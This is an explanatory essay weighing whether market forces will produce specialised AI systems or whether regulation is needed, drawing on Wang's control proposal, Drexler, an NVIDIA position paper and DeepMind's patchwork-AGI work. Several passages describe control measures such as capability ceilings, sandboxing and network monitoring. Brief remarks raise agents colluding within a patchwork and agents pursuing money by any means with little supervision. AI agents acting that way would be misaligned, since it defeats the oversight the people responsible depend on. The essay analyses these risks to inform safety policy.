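# Will markets produce specialised AI assembly lines, or is regulation needed?

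## What the disagreement is about

A general-purpose AI is a single system that can do many unrelated kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, repairing a program and explaining a blood test. A specialised AI does one kind of task well and has no broad abilities. Several specialised AIs form an AI assembly line when each does one step of a job and passes the result on. Many people who study the risks of AI would like to see more specialised systems, because a system with few abilities has fewer ways to do serious harm. They disagree about whether regulation is needed to bring this about. Some expect competition and cost to push companies towards specialised systems anyway, while others expect companies to keep building general-purpose ones until the law stops them.

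Both views appeared in an online forum discussion in December 2024. Weibing Wang had just posted *A Comprehensive Solution for the Safety and Controllability of Artificial Superintelligence* (2024), a roughly 100-page proposal for controlling superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks). In the discussion, Wang called specialisation a favourite idea. Wang wrote that assembly lines had made factory workers far more productive, and that AIs with different specialties, working the same way, would also be more efficient than all-powerful ones. Wang therefore thought it possible that the market would go in this direction "without special efforts".

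One commenter liked the idea but doubted the forecast, quoting Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that industry had "proven itself incapable to self-regulate". The quotation comes from *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), a magazine article that appeared 20 months earlier and accused AI companies of ignoring a list of old precautions. The commenter, not Tegmark, applied that charge to Wang's claim.

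Tegmark argues that companies did not hold back for the sake of safety, but Wang's forecast depends on limited AI being the cheaper product, not on companies' restraint. A record of broken precautions is therefore evidence against the forecast only where limits reduce a company's sales or slow it down. In reply to the commenter, Wang agreed that having rules would be better, because careless developers might give their systems abilities and permissions that the work doesn't need. The two sides disagree about what would happen without such rules.

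### Wang's seven types of AI

Wang sorts the powers an AI holds into five kinds. Intellectual power covers reasoning, learning and invention. Informational power is access to information systems such as the internet or a database. Mental power is influence over human minds or actions, and financial power is control of money and other assets. Military power covers anything physical that could serve as a weapon, including cars and robotic dogs. Wang then defines seven types of AI, matched to jobs, and gives each type a ceiling for each kind of power, on a scale from 0 (none) through 2 (an average human's) to 4 (more than any human's).

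| Type | Typical work | Ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| High intellectual power | Basic science, AI safety research | Information from its own field; contact with a few people; no financial or military power |
| High informational power | Analysing big data, running large information systems | Average human intellect; contact with a few people; no financial or military power |
| High mental power | Social media, government, company management | Average human intellect; information from its own field; no financial or military power |
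| High financial power | Asset management, automated trading | Average human intellect; information from its own field; contact with a few people; no military power |
| High military power | Industry, construction, transport, armed forces | Average human intellect; information from its own field; contact with a few people; no financial power |
| Regular intellectual | Teaching, the arts, marketing, customer service | Intellect that may exceed the human average; average access to information; contact with a few people; little financial power; no military power |
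| Regular physical | Housework, care, surgery | Average human intellect and physical power; less than average in everything else |

However brilliant it is, the research AI in the top row can read only its own field's literature and talk to only a handful of people, and it cannot spend money or operate dangerous machinery. It therefore needs partners to get an experiment done. Wang would group it with a regular intellectual AI and a regular physical AI, which would fetch the information and carry out the laboratory work. In this safety version of the assembly line, the hand-offs also serve as checks.

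Wang ranks specialisation among the top-priority measures, giving it the highest rating for reducing existential risk and the lowest for cost and likely resistance. These ratings are Wang's own judgements and are not based on data. The low rating for resistance is consistent with the market forecast, because few companies would have a reason to oppose restricted AI if it is also cheaper to make and run, as Wang believes.

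The research AI in the table works across mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, possibly at a level above any human, and most people would call it general. It is "specialised" mainly in what it is permitted to do. Wang could therefore be right about a market in restricted systems even if the most capable of them still had general abilities. How much this matters depends on how companies restrict them.

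### How developers make a general model and then narrow it

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The connections between them have adjustable strengths, called weights. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Instead, in training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

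In pre-training, which usually takes most of the computing power, developers feed the model huge amounts of data, mostly from the internet, to give it what the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls general background knowledge. The result is a base model. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, selected datasets and curated feedback. Finally, in what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls system integration, they combine the model with a user interface, content filters and anything else a working product needs.

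A company that wants a specialised AI can intervene at several of these points. The most common way is to fine-tune a general model on material from one field, such as tax law. This makes the model better at tax law. It isn't meant to remove the model's other abilities, though unused ones may fade.

Distillation produces a separate, smaller model. Given a text, a large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A small "student" model does the same, and training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the sum, over all candidate words, of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every word. If all the texts come from one field, the student performs well in that field and poorly in everything else.

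A developer can also skip the general model and train only on one field's data. This sometimes works well, as with self-driving cars, but *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows how it can fail. The researchers trained small networks to decide whether 16 particular digits in a string of ones and zeros contain an odd or an even number of ones. Of 40 networks trained on this puzzle alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When the researchers mixed in four easier puzzles, each covering four of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. The networks seem to have built the hard skill from the easier ones. For jobs like this puzzle, a developer has to train broadly even to get a narrow skill. But the researchers call their task fairly contrived, and it isn't clear how many real jobs resemble it.

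The last way is to restrict what the model can reach without changing the model itself. Wang suggests giving a shopping assistant a payment account with a spending limit, or giving a mathematics AI access only to mathematical literature. Such limits are easy to impose and to lift. Limits on training also depend on limits on access. Wang points out that a driving AI trained only on driving could pick up all sorts of other knowledge if someone connected it to the internet.

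A developer might try to cut the unwanted abilities out of a general model directly. Michaud and colleagues tried something close to this with a small language model, removing neurons and then retraining the rest on Python code. After enough retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those scored least useful for Python. The model's Python skills therefore did not appear to be separate from its other skills, at least not in a way that the scoring method could detect. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned models had lost their other abilities, which a safety regulator would most want to know.

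### The "experts" inside a single model

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts. In the forum discussion, the commenter mistakenly but understandably guessed that such a model might contain an AI psychiatrist, an AI mathematician and an AI biologist, and pass the conversation between them. If that were so, the leading general models would already contain the assembly line.

The experts are actually small pieces of network inside each layer, as another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, explained under *Reduce AI Self-Allegiance by saying "he" instead of "I"* (2024), a post the commenter wrote out of the same exchange. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has 257 experts in each of 58 layers, or about 15,000 in all. For every token (a word or part of a word), a router in each of these layers scores the experts and activates a few of them. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted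 by score, and passes on the sum. One short sentence can draw on thousands of experts. The design is meant to save computing by leaving most of the network idle at any moment.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model do specialise, but in small, concrete operations rather than whole professions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) labelled hundreds of experts automatically and found that they handle tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. A more recent study, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), looked at individual neurons in six models and picked out the 6.25% that contributed most to each field. Two batches of text from the same field shared 58–74% of these neurons, against 15–24% for texts from different fields. Some neurons therefore do lean towards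 medicine or code, but they are spread over many experts that also work on other fields. Nesov's remark that experts have only vague links to coherent concepts now looks a little too strong, but the correction stands. A mixture-of-experts model is one general-purpose AI, and its maker cannot extract its mathematical ability and sell it separately.

### Three questions that the debate merges

The question "Will the market produce specialised AI?" can mean at least three things, and answering yes to one leaves the others largely unanswered.

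Both sides can probably agree that specialised AI will be common, although that depends on the definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement on technical safety research, treats self-driving cars as narrow and any system that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks as general-purpose. Wang cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman ability in a specific domain. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because such models have many other uses in biology.

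Whether specialised AI will displace general AI is much harder to establish. Counting specialised products won't settle it, because fine-tuning and distillation both start from an existing larger or broader model. A thousand narrow products could all be built from one general model, and their sales would then pay for the next general model. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most competent AI in any particular field was a general system, and that developers typically made field-specific models by fine-tuning general ones.

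*Will a specialised AI stay limited enough to be safe?* It may retain hidden abilities from the general model it was built from, or its owner may later widen its permissions. Limited AIs may also be far more capable together. *AGIs as collectives* argues that the combined abilities of many cooperating agents exceed those of any one of them, and that it may make more sense to think of the group as a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The essay compares this to how humans came to dominate chimpanzees through the shared culture of millions of people, which no single clever human could have done. Wang conceded on the forum that if all the experts in a team passively obey a leader AI, the team is essentially no different from a single superintelligence. Wang's proposal therefore lets each AI refuse a task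 that breaks the rules, but it is unclear whether companies would pay for AIs that can refuse.

Each side's view implies things that an observer could check. If Wang is right, buyers should gradually move away from general systems as AI matures and price starts to matter more than raw ability. The best AI for legal work would be no good at chemistry, and the companies that now build general models would find fewer customers willing to pay for breadth. The limits on what each system can do should also hold without inspectors, because extra capabilities would raise its cost without improving its work.

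If the commenter's use of Tegmark is right, the best system in most fields will probably remain a general one, with many "specialised" products being a thin layer on top of it. Companies will likely give their systems more access to the internet, money and other software whenever customers will pay for it, and a company that promises limits will tend to drop them once a rival operates without them. Safer designs, including the controllable "tool AI" that Tegmark favours, will probably spread mainly where the law requires them.

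Wang expects specialisation to arrive in a second stage, after developers shift from competing on ability to cutting costs, so general models that keep improving before then do not refute the forecast. A better test would be markets where AI is already good enough for the job and buyers choose mostly on price. If general models keep winning there too, that would count heavily against the forecast.

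## Why markets might favour specialised AI

Wang's assembly line is a version of the division of labour, an old idea in economics in which each worker does one part of a job. Adam Smith gave the classic account of it in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith also saw a limit to it that applies to AI too.

### The pin factory

Smith describes a small workshop that made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it and a third cut it. There were about 18 operations in all, and some men did two or three. Ten men made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that a man working alone, with no training in the trade, could not have made 20 a day and might not have made one. On these figures, the division of labour raised output per man at least 240-fold.

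Smith attributes this to practice, saved time and invention. A worker who repeats one simple operation all day gets very good at it and loses no time changing tools and settling into a different task. People who concentrate on a single operation also tend to find ways of mechanising it. Smith tells of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine, which then worked the valve for him while he played.

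The benefit of practice carries over to AI fairly well, since fine-tuning a model on one task is a kind of practice. The time saved by not switching tasks hardly carries over, because a model can answer a tax question and then a medical one without a pause. Invention carries over in a changed form. Engineers who work on one narrow task may find a much cheaper way of doing it, perhaps with an ordinary program and no AI.

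The 240-fold gain is a poor guide to what specialisation could do for AI, because Smith compares trained pin-makers who had some machinery with a man who had neither training nor machinery. A general-purpose AI is more like a worker who has learned many trades, and Smith's figures for nail-making cover that case. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day. One who had made nails before, but not as his main work, rarely managed more than 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work made over 2,300. The full-time specialists therefore made two to three times as many nails as competent generalists, and a gain of that size would still be a large advantage for a company competing on price.

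Specialists also need enough customers, as Smith explains in the chapter *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*. A nailer who makes 1,000 nails a day will make 300,000 in a working year. Smith reckoned that in the remote Scottish Highlands he could not have sold even one day's output in a year. Highland farmers therefore did their own butchering, baking and brewing, and a country carpenter made everything from cabinets to wagons. Cheap transport lets specialists reach more customers. A ship with six or eight men could carry 200 tons of goods from London to Edinburgh's port and bring as much back in about six weeks. The same job would have taken 50 wagons, 100 men and 400 horses by road. Specialisation therefore began along coasts and rivers.

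AI companies can deliver a model's answers almost anywhere in seconds, for less than it costs to ship goods. Even an obscure task may therefore attract enough buyers worldwide to support a specialised model.

Farming was an exception for a different reason. Ploughing, sowing and reaping happen at different times of year, so a full-time reaper would be idle for most of the year. Smith observed that one person often did all three jobs. A specialised AI whose task comes up only occasionally has the same problem, because its owner pays for the chips whether or not they are in use. In the forum discussion under the post *A solution for AGI ASI safety*, Wang suggested that several kinds of work could share one specialist to keep it busy.

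### Paying for ability that a job does not use

Wang's main economic claim is that most jobs do not need a versatile AI, so an employer who uses one pays for ability that goes to waste. In Wang's example, a customer-service AI has to solve common problems, and being as clever as Einstein would not help it. An AI that answers questions also has to reply promptly, but it gains nothing from thinking faster than that requires. On this view, a company that leaves out the excess ability and speed should spend less on both making and running the AI.

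Wang also sees an opportunity for smaller companies. As general models grow, fewer organisations can afford the computing power to train one, but a small firm may still be able to build a model for healthcare, finance or law.

Part of the argument rests on a comparison with human society. In the forum discussion, Wang asked whether anyone could imagine a person who was at once a Nobel Prize-winning scientist, the president, the richest man and an Olympic champion. Peter Steinberger, who created the personal AI assistant OpenClaw, made a similar argument on a podcast, according to Briefly's *OpenClaw creator makes a case for 'specialized intelligence' over superintelligence*. He asked whether one person could make an iPhone or go to space, and argued that people achieve such things by specialising.

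People specialise partly because learning a trade takes years, which limits how many they can learn. This limit matters less for AI. Once a company has trained a model in both medicine and law, it can copy the model as often as it likes, and each copy can keep up both subjects. Running costs are a stronger reason to specialise. If a model has to be bigger to cover more subjects, each answer costs more, and making more copies doesn't reduce that cost.

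Wang's examples also do not distinguish between saving money with a less intelligent AI and saving money with one that covers fewer subjects. An AI without Einstein's intelligence might still answer simple questions on every subject. A buyer who wanted to save money could therefore choose a small general model. Wang would then be right that buyers avoid paying for ability they do not use, but wrong that this leads them to specialised AI.

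### The break-even point

Whether a specialist saves money depends on how often its task comes up. Suppose that a general model costs g per task, a specialist costs s per task, and building the specialist costs F. For N tasks, the general model costs gN and the specialist costs F + sN. The specialist is cheaper when F + sN < gN, which rearranges to

N > F / (g − s).

With hypothetical prices of g = $0.10, s = $0.01 and F = $90,000, each task sent to the specialist saves nine cents, so the firm needs 90,000 / 0.09 = one million tasks to recover the cost of building the specialist.

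| Number of tasks | Total cost with the general model | Total cost with the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $91,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $190,000 |

The Highland nailer is in the top row. But one firm doesn't have to supply all the tasks itself. A vendor that sold the same specialist to 50 firms with 20,000 tasks each would also reach a million tasks.

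In this example, the cost of building the specialist affects the threshold much more than the cost of running it. If the specialist cost nothing to run, the threshold would fall only to 900,000 tasks. If it cost $9,000 to build instead of $90,000, the threshold would fall to 100,000.

The rule also limits how finely a firm can divide a job. Suppose it splits the job into 18 steps, as in the pin factory, and spends $90,000 on a specialist for each. If the whole line still costs one cent per job to run, the firm now needs 18 million jobs to break even, before counting the cost of passing work from one AI to the next.

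The calculation so far assumes that the specialist does the work as well as the general model. If it fails on some fraction e of the tasks, and the firm sends those to the general model, the average running cost rises to s + eg and the threshold becomes F / (g(1 − e) − s). A specialist that fails one time in five would still pay for itself after about 1.3 million tasks, and the saving disappears only at a failure rate of 90%. When the price gap is big, a firm can therefore save money even with a fairly unreliable specialist, as long as it can spot the failures cheaply. That may not be possible for some errors, such as a wrong figure in a tax return.

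The same arithmetic gives some support to Wang's view that ability comes first, then lower costs and specialisation. A firm with 100,000 tasks a month needs ten months to recover its $90,000. If a much better general model makes the specialist obsolete after six months, the firm will have lost $36,000. Investing in a specialist is therefore riskier while general models are improving quickly. Wang offers no evidence that technologies usually develop in this order, although computer chips have done so to some extent.

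### Many services instead of one agent

Wang's cost argument works best for routine tasks. It is less clear how a market of specialists would handle a request that nobody has built a specialist for. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, gives one answer.

Drexler calls the proposal Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft part. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. To develop a service, AI systems would interpret a client's request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test one, monitor its performance and improve it. Human researchers already do these tasks, and Drexler expects AI to take them over one at a time. The collection of services could then keep extending itself without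 any single system that rewrites its own program and pursues its own goals.

Drexler pictures the possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers a small area. Software converts a request into a list of numbers that gives its position, then looks for the nearest services. By 2019, Alibaba was recommending products with a search method that could find the 100 nearest entries among more than ten million within milliseconds. If the request falls in a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a new model to fill it. If that fails, broader research services look for a better design or better data. Together, the services could in time do whatever a general AI could do.

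Drexler's development services lower F in the break-even rule. If they could build a specialist for $900, it would pay for itself after 10,000 tasks, and many more kinds of task would justify a specialist.

Drexler concludes from this that all-purpose agents offer buyers no compelling value. Customers want the car driven or the theorem proved, and they care about quality, reliability and price. An AI translator doesn't need the ability to develop AI, so there is little reason to build that in. Pressure to cut costs should also lead developers to limit a system's computation to its task. Keeping the development process separate also lets engineers test a stable product thoroughly before release and pool the experience of many copies, as makers of self-driving cars do.

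One weakness in this argument is that buyers' interests are not always the same as society's. If an owner could tell an agent to make money by any available means, with hardly any supervision, the agent would be very valuable to that owner even if it produced nothing useful for anyone else.

Drexler's AI services are also less specialised than they sound. A superb translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler is happy for it to have that knowledge as long as it uses it only for translation. A system with a narrow task could therefore have extremely broad knowledge, so his account gives little reason to expect market forces to produce AIs without dangerous knowledge.

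Drexler also did not expect the market to prevent AGI. Good enough AI services would make AGI easier to build, and many people want to build it for its own sake, so Drexler thought it would probably arrive "unless actively prevented". The services also bring their own dangers. Criminals could use them, companies could use them to make products more addictive, and a group of connected services might begin to behave like a single agent without anyone planning it.

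The report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Reviewing it in 2023, Drexler judged that the services model still fitted reality quite well, but admitted that language models were unlike anything in the report. The report had described specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single general model could provide many services, and developers fitted it to particular roles with fine-tuning and written instructions. Drexler concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

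Drexler also conceded that language models had weakened the report's argument that fitting every ability into a single system would be far more complicated than coordinating many services. In 2023 Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful all-purpose agents, but thought people would probably build them anyway.

### Small models for routine work

A company can start with a general model and later replace it with something cheaper. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that makers of agents should do this. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software or other tools. It calls a language model many times, mostly for small, repetitive jobs such as working out what the user wants, extracting data from a document or writing a short piece of code.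 Most agents send all these calls to one large general model.

The researchers count a model as small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed for one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the small model takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough.

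These figures suggest that the tenfold price gap in the worked example is, if anything, cautious, and that computing is a minor part of F, with most of the money going on data collection, testing and staff. But the cost gap is about as large as the 10- to 25-fold gap in size, so size alone could explain most of it. A small general-purpose model would cost the same to run as a small specialist one. Large mixture-of-experts models also use only part of their network for each word, which should narrow the gap in computation.

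A better argument in the paper is that specialised models are more reliable. The software around an agent needs answers in one exact format. A general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, which can break the next step. Developers can train a small model to use a single format every time.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* also describes how a company could switch to small models. The company first records its agent's calls and the answers it receives, then removes personal and confidential information. Software sorts the calls into groups of similar tasks. For each group, the company picks a small model and fine-tunes it on the recorded examples, in some cases by distillation from the large model. It repeats the process as users' needs change, so F is partly a recurring cost. The small models are trained on the large model's answers, so somebody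 has to run the large model first.

To estimate how far this could go, the researchers looked at three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Work that would still favour a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with AIs as product manager, architect and engineers | About 60% | Software architecture, planning, debugging |
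| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | About 40% | Reasoning in several steps, long conversations |
| Cradle | Operates computer programs by looking at the screen | About 70% | Changing screen layouts, unexpected errors |

The researchers estimated these percentages by judging the kinds of call each agent makes, not by swapping in small models and measuring the results. Even if the percentages are right, they limit the savings. At the prices in the worked example, 100 calls to the general model cost $10. If a small model takes over 60 of them, the bill falls to $4.60, and it could not fall below $4 even if the small model were free. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the calls that stay with the general model are likely to be the long and difficult ones.

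The large model would therefore keep a good share of the work, and probably most of the revenue. The paper itself recommends mixed systems that use small models by default and a large one when a task needs it. Such systems would make specialised AI very common without displacing general AI.

The researchers also answer several objections, with mixed success. Critics point out that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. The researchers reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, that a small model can reason for longer at the same cost, and that agents break their work into steps too simple to need deep understanding. The last reply is plausible for data extraction but helps less with planning, since something still has to break the work down. The researchers also cite small models that match much larger ones, but some of the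 larger models are older. Hugging Face's SmolLM2, for example, matched models with 70 billion parameters from two years earlier.

Another objection is that large general models are cheaper in practice because they serve everyone. A provider with millions of varied customers can keep its chips busy, while a specialised model may sit idle, like Smith's reaper. A company that runs its own small models must also hire people to maintain them. The researchers accept that this view is valid and that "the jury is still out", though they point to better scheduling software and falling set-up costs. This is a large concession, because the same paper describes small models as "necessarily" more economical for the vast majority of uses.

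If small models are so much cheaper, it is odd that more companies don't already use them. The researchers blame habit, heavy investment in data centres for large models, tests that reward general ability, and a lack of publicity. They accept that the industry may keep using large models just because it started with them. Low adoption could also mean that small models have costs the researchers overlooked.

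NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper recommends or cites several of its products, including its Nemotron-H and Hymba models and its Dynamo software for running models, and asks readers to send comments to an NVIDIA address. According to a footnote, the views are the authors' own. It isn't obvious whether NVIDIA's interest favours small models or large ones, because the company sells chips for both and benefits whenever people use more AI. The cost figures still deserve some caution.

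### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI might first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills that pass work to one another. They call this patchwork AGI.

Their example is a financial report that none of the four agents involved could have produced alone. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth runs code to look for trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

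Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour specialised AI. A leading general model's extra quality is rarely worth the extra money, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Their demand gives other companies a reason to build specialised agents, along with routers that send each task to a suitable agent. The researchers think that custom models may remain slightly cheaper even if the leading models drop sharply in price. But a slight saving may not justify building a custom model. If the general model in the worked example cost two cents per task, the specialist would save only one cent per task and would need nine million tasks to pay for itself.

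Their other reason for expecting a patchwork was that single models had uneven skills. In 2025 most models could not complete software tasks that took a person three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this reason is somewhat weaker. The argument from cost does not depend on it.

A specialised agent does not need a specialised model. Developers add instructions, tools and control software to a model, and this "scaffolding" often makes the agent better in one field and worse in others. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of one underlying model. Four agents with different jobs could therefore all run on the same general-purpose AI, with all the revenue going to the company that made it.

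Such a network will grow faster if its members can work together easily. Developers have begun to agree on common standards, including the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which help agents find and use one another's skills, roughly as coastal shipping helped Smith's tradesmen reach more customers. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult. If connecting them becomes almost effortless, the network could grow more complex faster than anyone can put safety measures in place.

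They therefore want someone to govern the network, even though they expect the market to create it. The developer of a single AGI can test it and add safeguards before release. Nobody develops a patchwork AGI as a whole, so nobody can do this for it. It might emerge slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator, and people might not recognise it at first. Agents could collude, and it may be hard to say who is responsible for a failure when so many agents contributed to it.

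Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. Agents would work in an enclosed environment and get outside data through approved channels instead of browsing the web freely. A person would check their code, payments and messages before these took effect outside that environment. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve and watch for clusters that begin to cooperate closely and permanently.

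Wang could therefore be right that the market will produce specialised AI by itself, and regulation could still be necessary. Regulators would have to examine what the agents in a patchwork can do together, because if they tested one model at a time, they might approve every agent and never look at the combination. The controls that Tomašev and colleagues propose would also slow agents down and cost money, so a company that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage.

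## Why markets might favour general-purpose AI

Smith's pin-makers specialised because people have limits, some of which software doesn't share. If people divide work mainly because of human limits, the pin factory's success is weak evidence that AI companies will divide work among specialised AIs.

### Human limits and software

A person takes years to learn a trade and can be in only one place at a time, so a town that wants both surgery and legal advice has to train two people.

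*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, models how the time workers spend learning affects their output. The workers start out identical. Each divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks a product requires, and spends some of the time on each task learning to do it better. A worker with half as many tasks has twice as long to learn and practise each one. In the paper's main example, output per worker is proportional to n^θ, where n is the number of workers who share the tasks and θ measures how much extra learning time adds to skill. If θ is 0.5, four workers who divide a job each produce twice as much as four who each do the whole job.

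In Becker and Murphy's model, workers gain from specialising mainly because they have more time to learn each task. This gain largely disappears for AI, because a company can train one model in both medicine and law and then copy it. Running costs are still a reason to specialise, as is the risk that training on one subject makes a model worse at another.

Wang remarks that nobody is at once a Nobel Prize-winning scientist, the president, the richest man and an Olympic champion. Science and government each take up a person's whole working life, but two copies of one model could do both jobs at the same time. The copies would look like two specialists, although the developer had trained only one AI. Different Olympic sports call for different bodies, and different physical tasks call for different robots, but one model could control several kinds of robot. Only one person at a time can be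 president or the richest man, but that doesn't limit what anyone can learn.

People with great wealth sometimes also hold high office. Societies that keep the two apart do so through laws about conflicts of interest and campaign money, because the labour market does not separate them. Wang's ceilings, which stop an AI with high financial power from also having military power, are more like those laws than like the division of labour in a pin factory.

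### One training run, many products

Economies of scope exist when one producer can make two products more cheaply than two separate producers could. In symbols, C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y), where C(x, y) is the cost of making quantities x and y of the two products together. Sheep farming is a simple example, because one flock supplies both wool and meat.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an online essay written about four years after Drexler's report on AI services, applies the idea to AI with a hypothetical example. If automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and take a long time to reach the rest. Now suppose $999 billion of that went on a general model, which developers could then adapt to each task for $1 billion. The first task would still cost $1 trillion, but ten tasks would cost $1.009 trillion in total instead of $10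 trillion.

The example assumes that a model for one task costs as much as a general one, which is often false. If a company could train a narrow model from scratch for $10 billion, the general route would be cheaper only if it covered more than 111 tasks. The economy contains far more tasks than that, so the conclusion still holds when narrow models cost much less.

Learning in one field can also help in another, as with the digit puzzle that small networks learned only alongside easier ones. Similarly, Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A tax adviser and a nurse both have to follow instructions, notice when something doesn't add up and explain it to a worried client. If a hundred AI services each needed those faculties, it would probably be cheaper to build them once in a single system.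 Ngo adds that a system able to pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would not need retraining for each one. Under the break-even rule, such a general model would have almost no building cost for a new task, while a specialist would have to recover its building cost each time.

These are good reasons to train a general model, but a company that owns one may still prefer to sell something narrower. The essay on Drexler's model predicts that specialised AIs will survive because smaller models cost less to run. Once developers have adapted a general model to a task, they will want to compress it as far as they can without ruining its performance. They could probably compress a translation AI a great deal, but an AI that ran a company would benefit from knowing a bit of everything, so its owner would gain little by shrinking it.

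### The cost of working together

Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. Becker and Murphy argue that in modern economies the limit more often comes from coordination costs, the costs of getting specialists to work together. Most paediatricians in a city don't specialise in one childhood disease, even though there are enough sick children to keep such specialists busy. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several narrow specialists, who would then have to compare notes. Doctors do specialise in illnesses such as childhood cancer and liver disease, where the extra knowledge justifies the extra coordination.

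Becker and Murphy also question Smith's pin factory example. England had several pin factories, and pins were cheap to ship, so the owners could have merged them and divided the work more finely. If they kept the factories separate because a larger workforce would have been too hard to coordinate, then the size of the market did not limit specialisation.

In the model, each worker's net output is y = B(n) − C(n), where B is what a worker produces in a team of n specialists and C is the worker's share of the coordination cost. Both rise as the team grows. The team is the best size when one more member would add as much to C as to B. The figures below are hypothetical, with B = 10√n and C = n.

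| Team size | Output per worker | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In a town with only nine workers, a team would stop growing at nine members, as Smith predicted, while in a city with a million workers it would stop at 25. If coordination cost half as much, the best team size would be 100, four times as large.

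Some of these costs should be lower for AI. Becker and Murphy mention workers who shirk because they receive only a small share of what the team earns, but copies of an AI don't draw a salary. They also mention misunderstandings between specialists, which can still happen when AIs pass work to one another. A third cost, which economists call hold-up, arises when the specialists come from different vendors. A vendor whose AI does one step of a line can raise its price once the customer has built the other steps around it.

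Wang could also find support in this theory. Becker and Murphy argue that growing knowledge raises the gains from specialisation. They report that probably no more than 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the early 1990s. AI systems that know more might also divide their work more finely. But Becker and Murphy also point out that it gets harder and harder for one person to acquire more knowledge. Developers can build a bigger network when they need room for more, so AI may not specialise as medicine did.

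### Adding hand-offs to the break-even rule

The worked example for the basic rule had a general model that cost $0.10 per job and specialists that cost $0.01, with $90,000 to build them. It left out the hand-off cost, which is the money, time and errors added when one AI passes a job to the next. If each job involves k hand-offs that cost c each, the assembly line pays for itself after

N = F / (g − s − kc)

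jobs. Here F is the cost of building the whole line, s is what all its steps together cost to run for one job, and g is the price of having the general model do the job instead.

A line of three specialists has two hand-offs. If each costs two cents, the saving per job drops from nine cents to five, and the firm has to process 1.8 million jobs instead of one million. Computing may be only a small part of that cost. If one hand-off in 500 garbles the job and an employee needs $10 worth of time to fix it, the errors alone cost two cents per hand-off.

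If the general model's price then halves to $0.05 per job, it matches the line's running cost, so the firm cannot recover its $90,000 at any volume.

| Situation | Saving per job | Jobs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| No hand-offs | $0.09 | 1 million |
| Two hand-offs at $0.02 | $0.05 | 1.8 million |
| Two hand-offs, and only the general model's price halves | None | No number is enough |
| Two hand-offs, and every running cost halves | $0.025 | 3.6 million |
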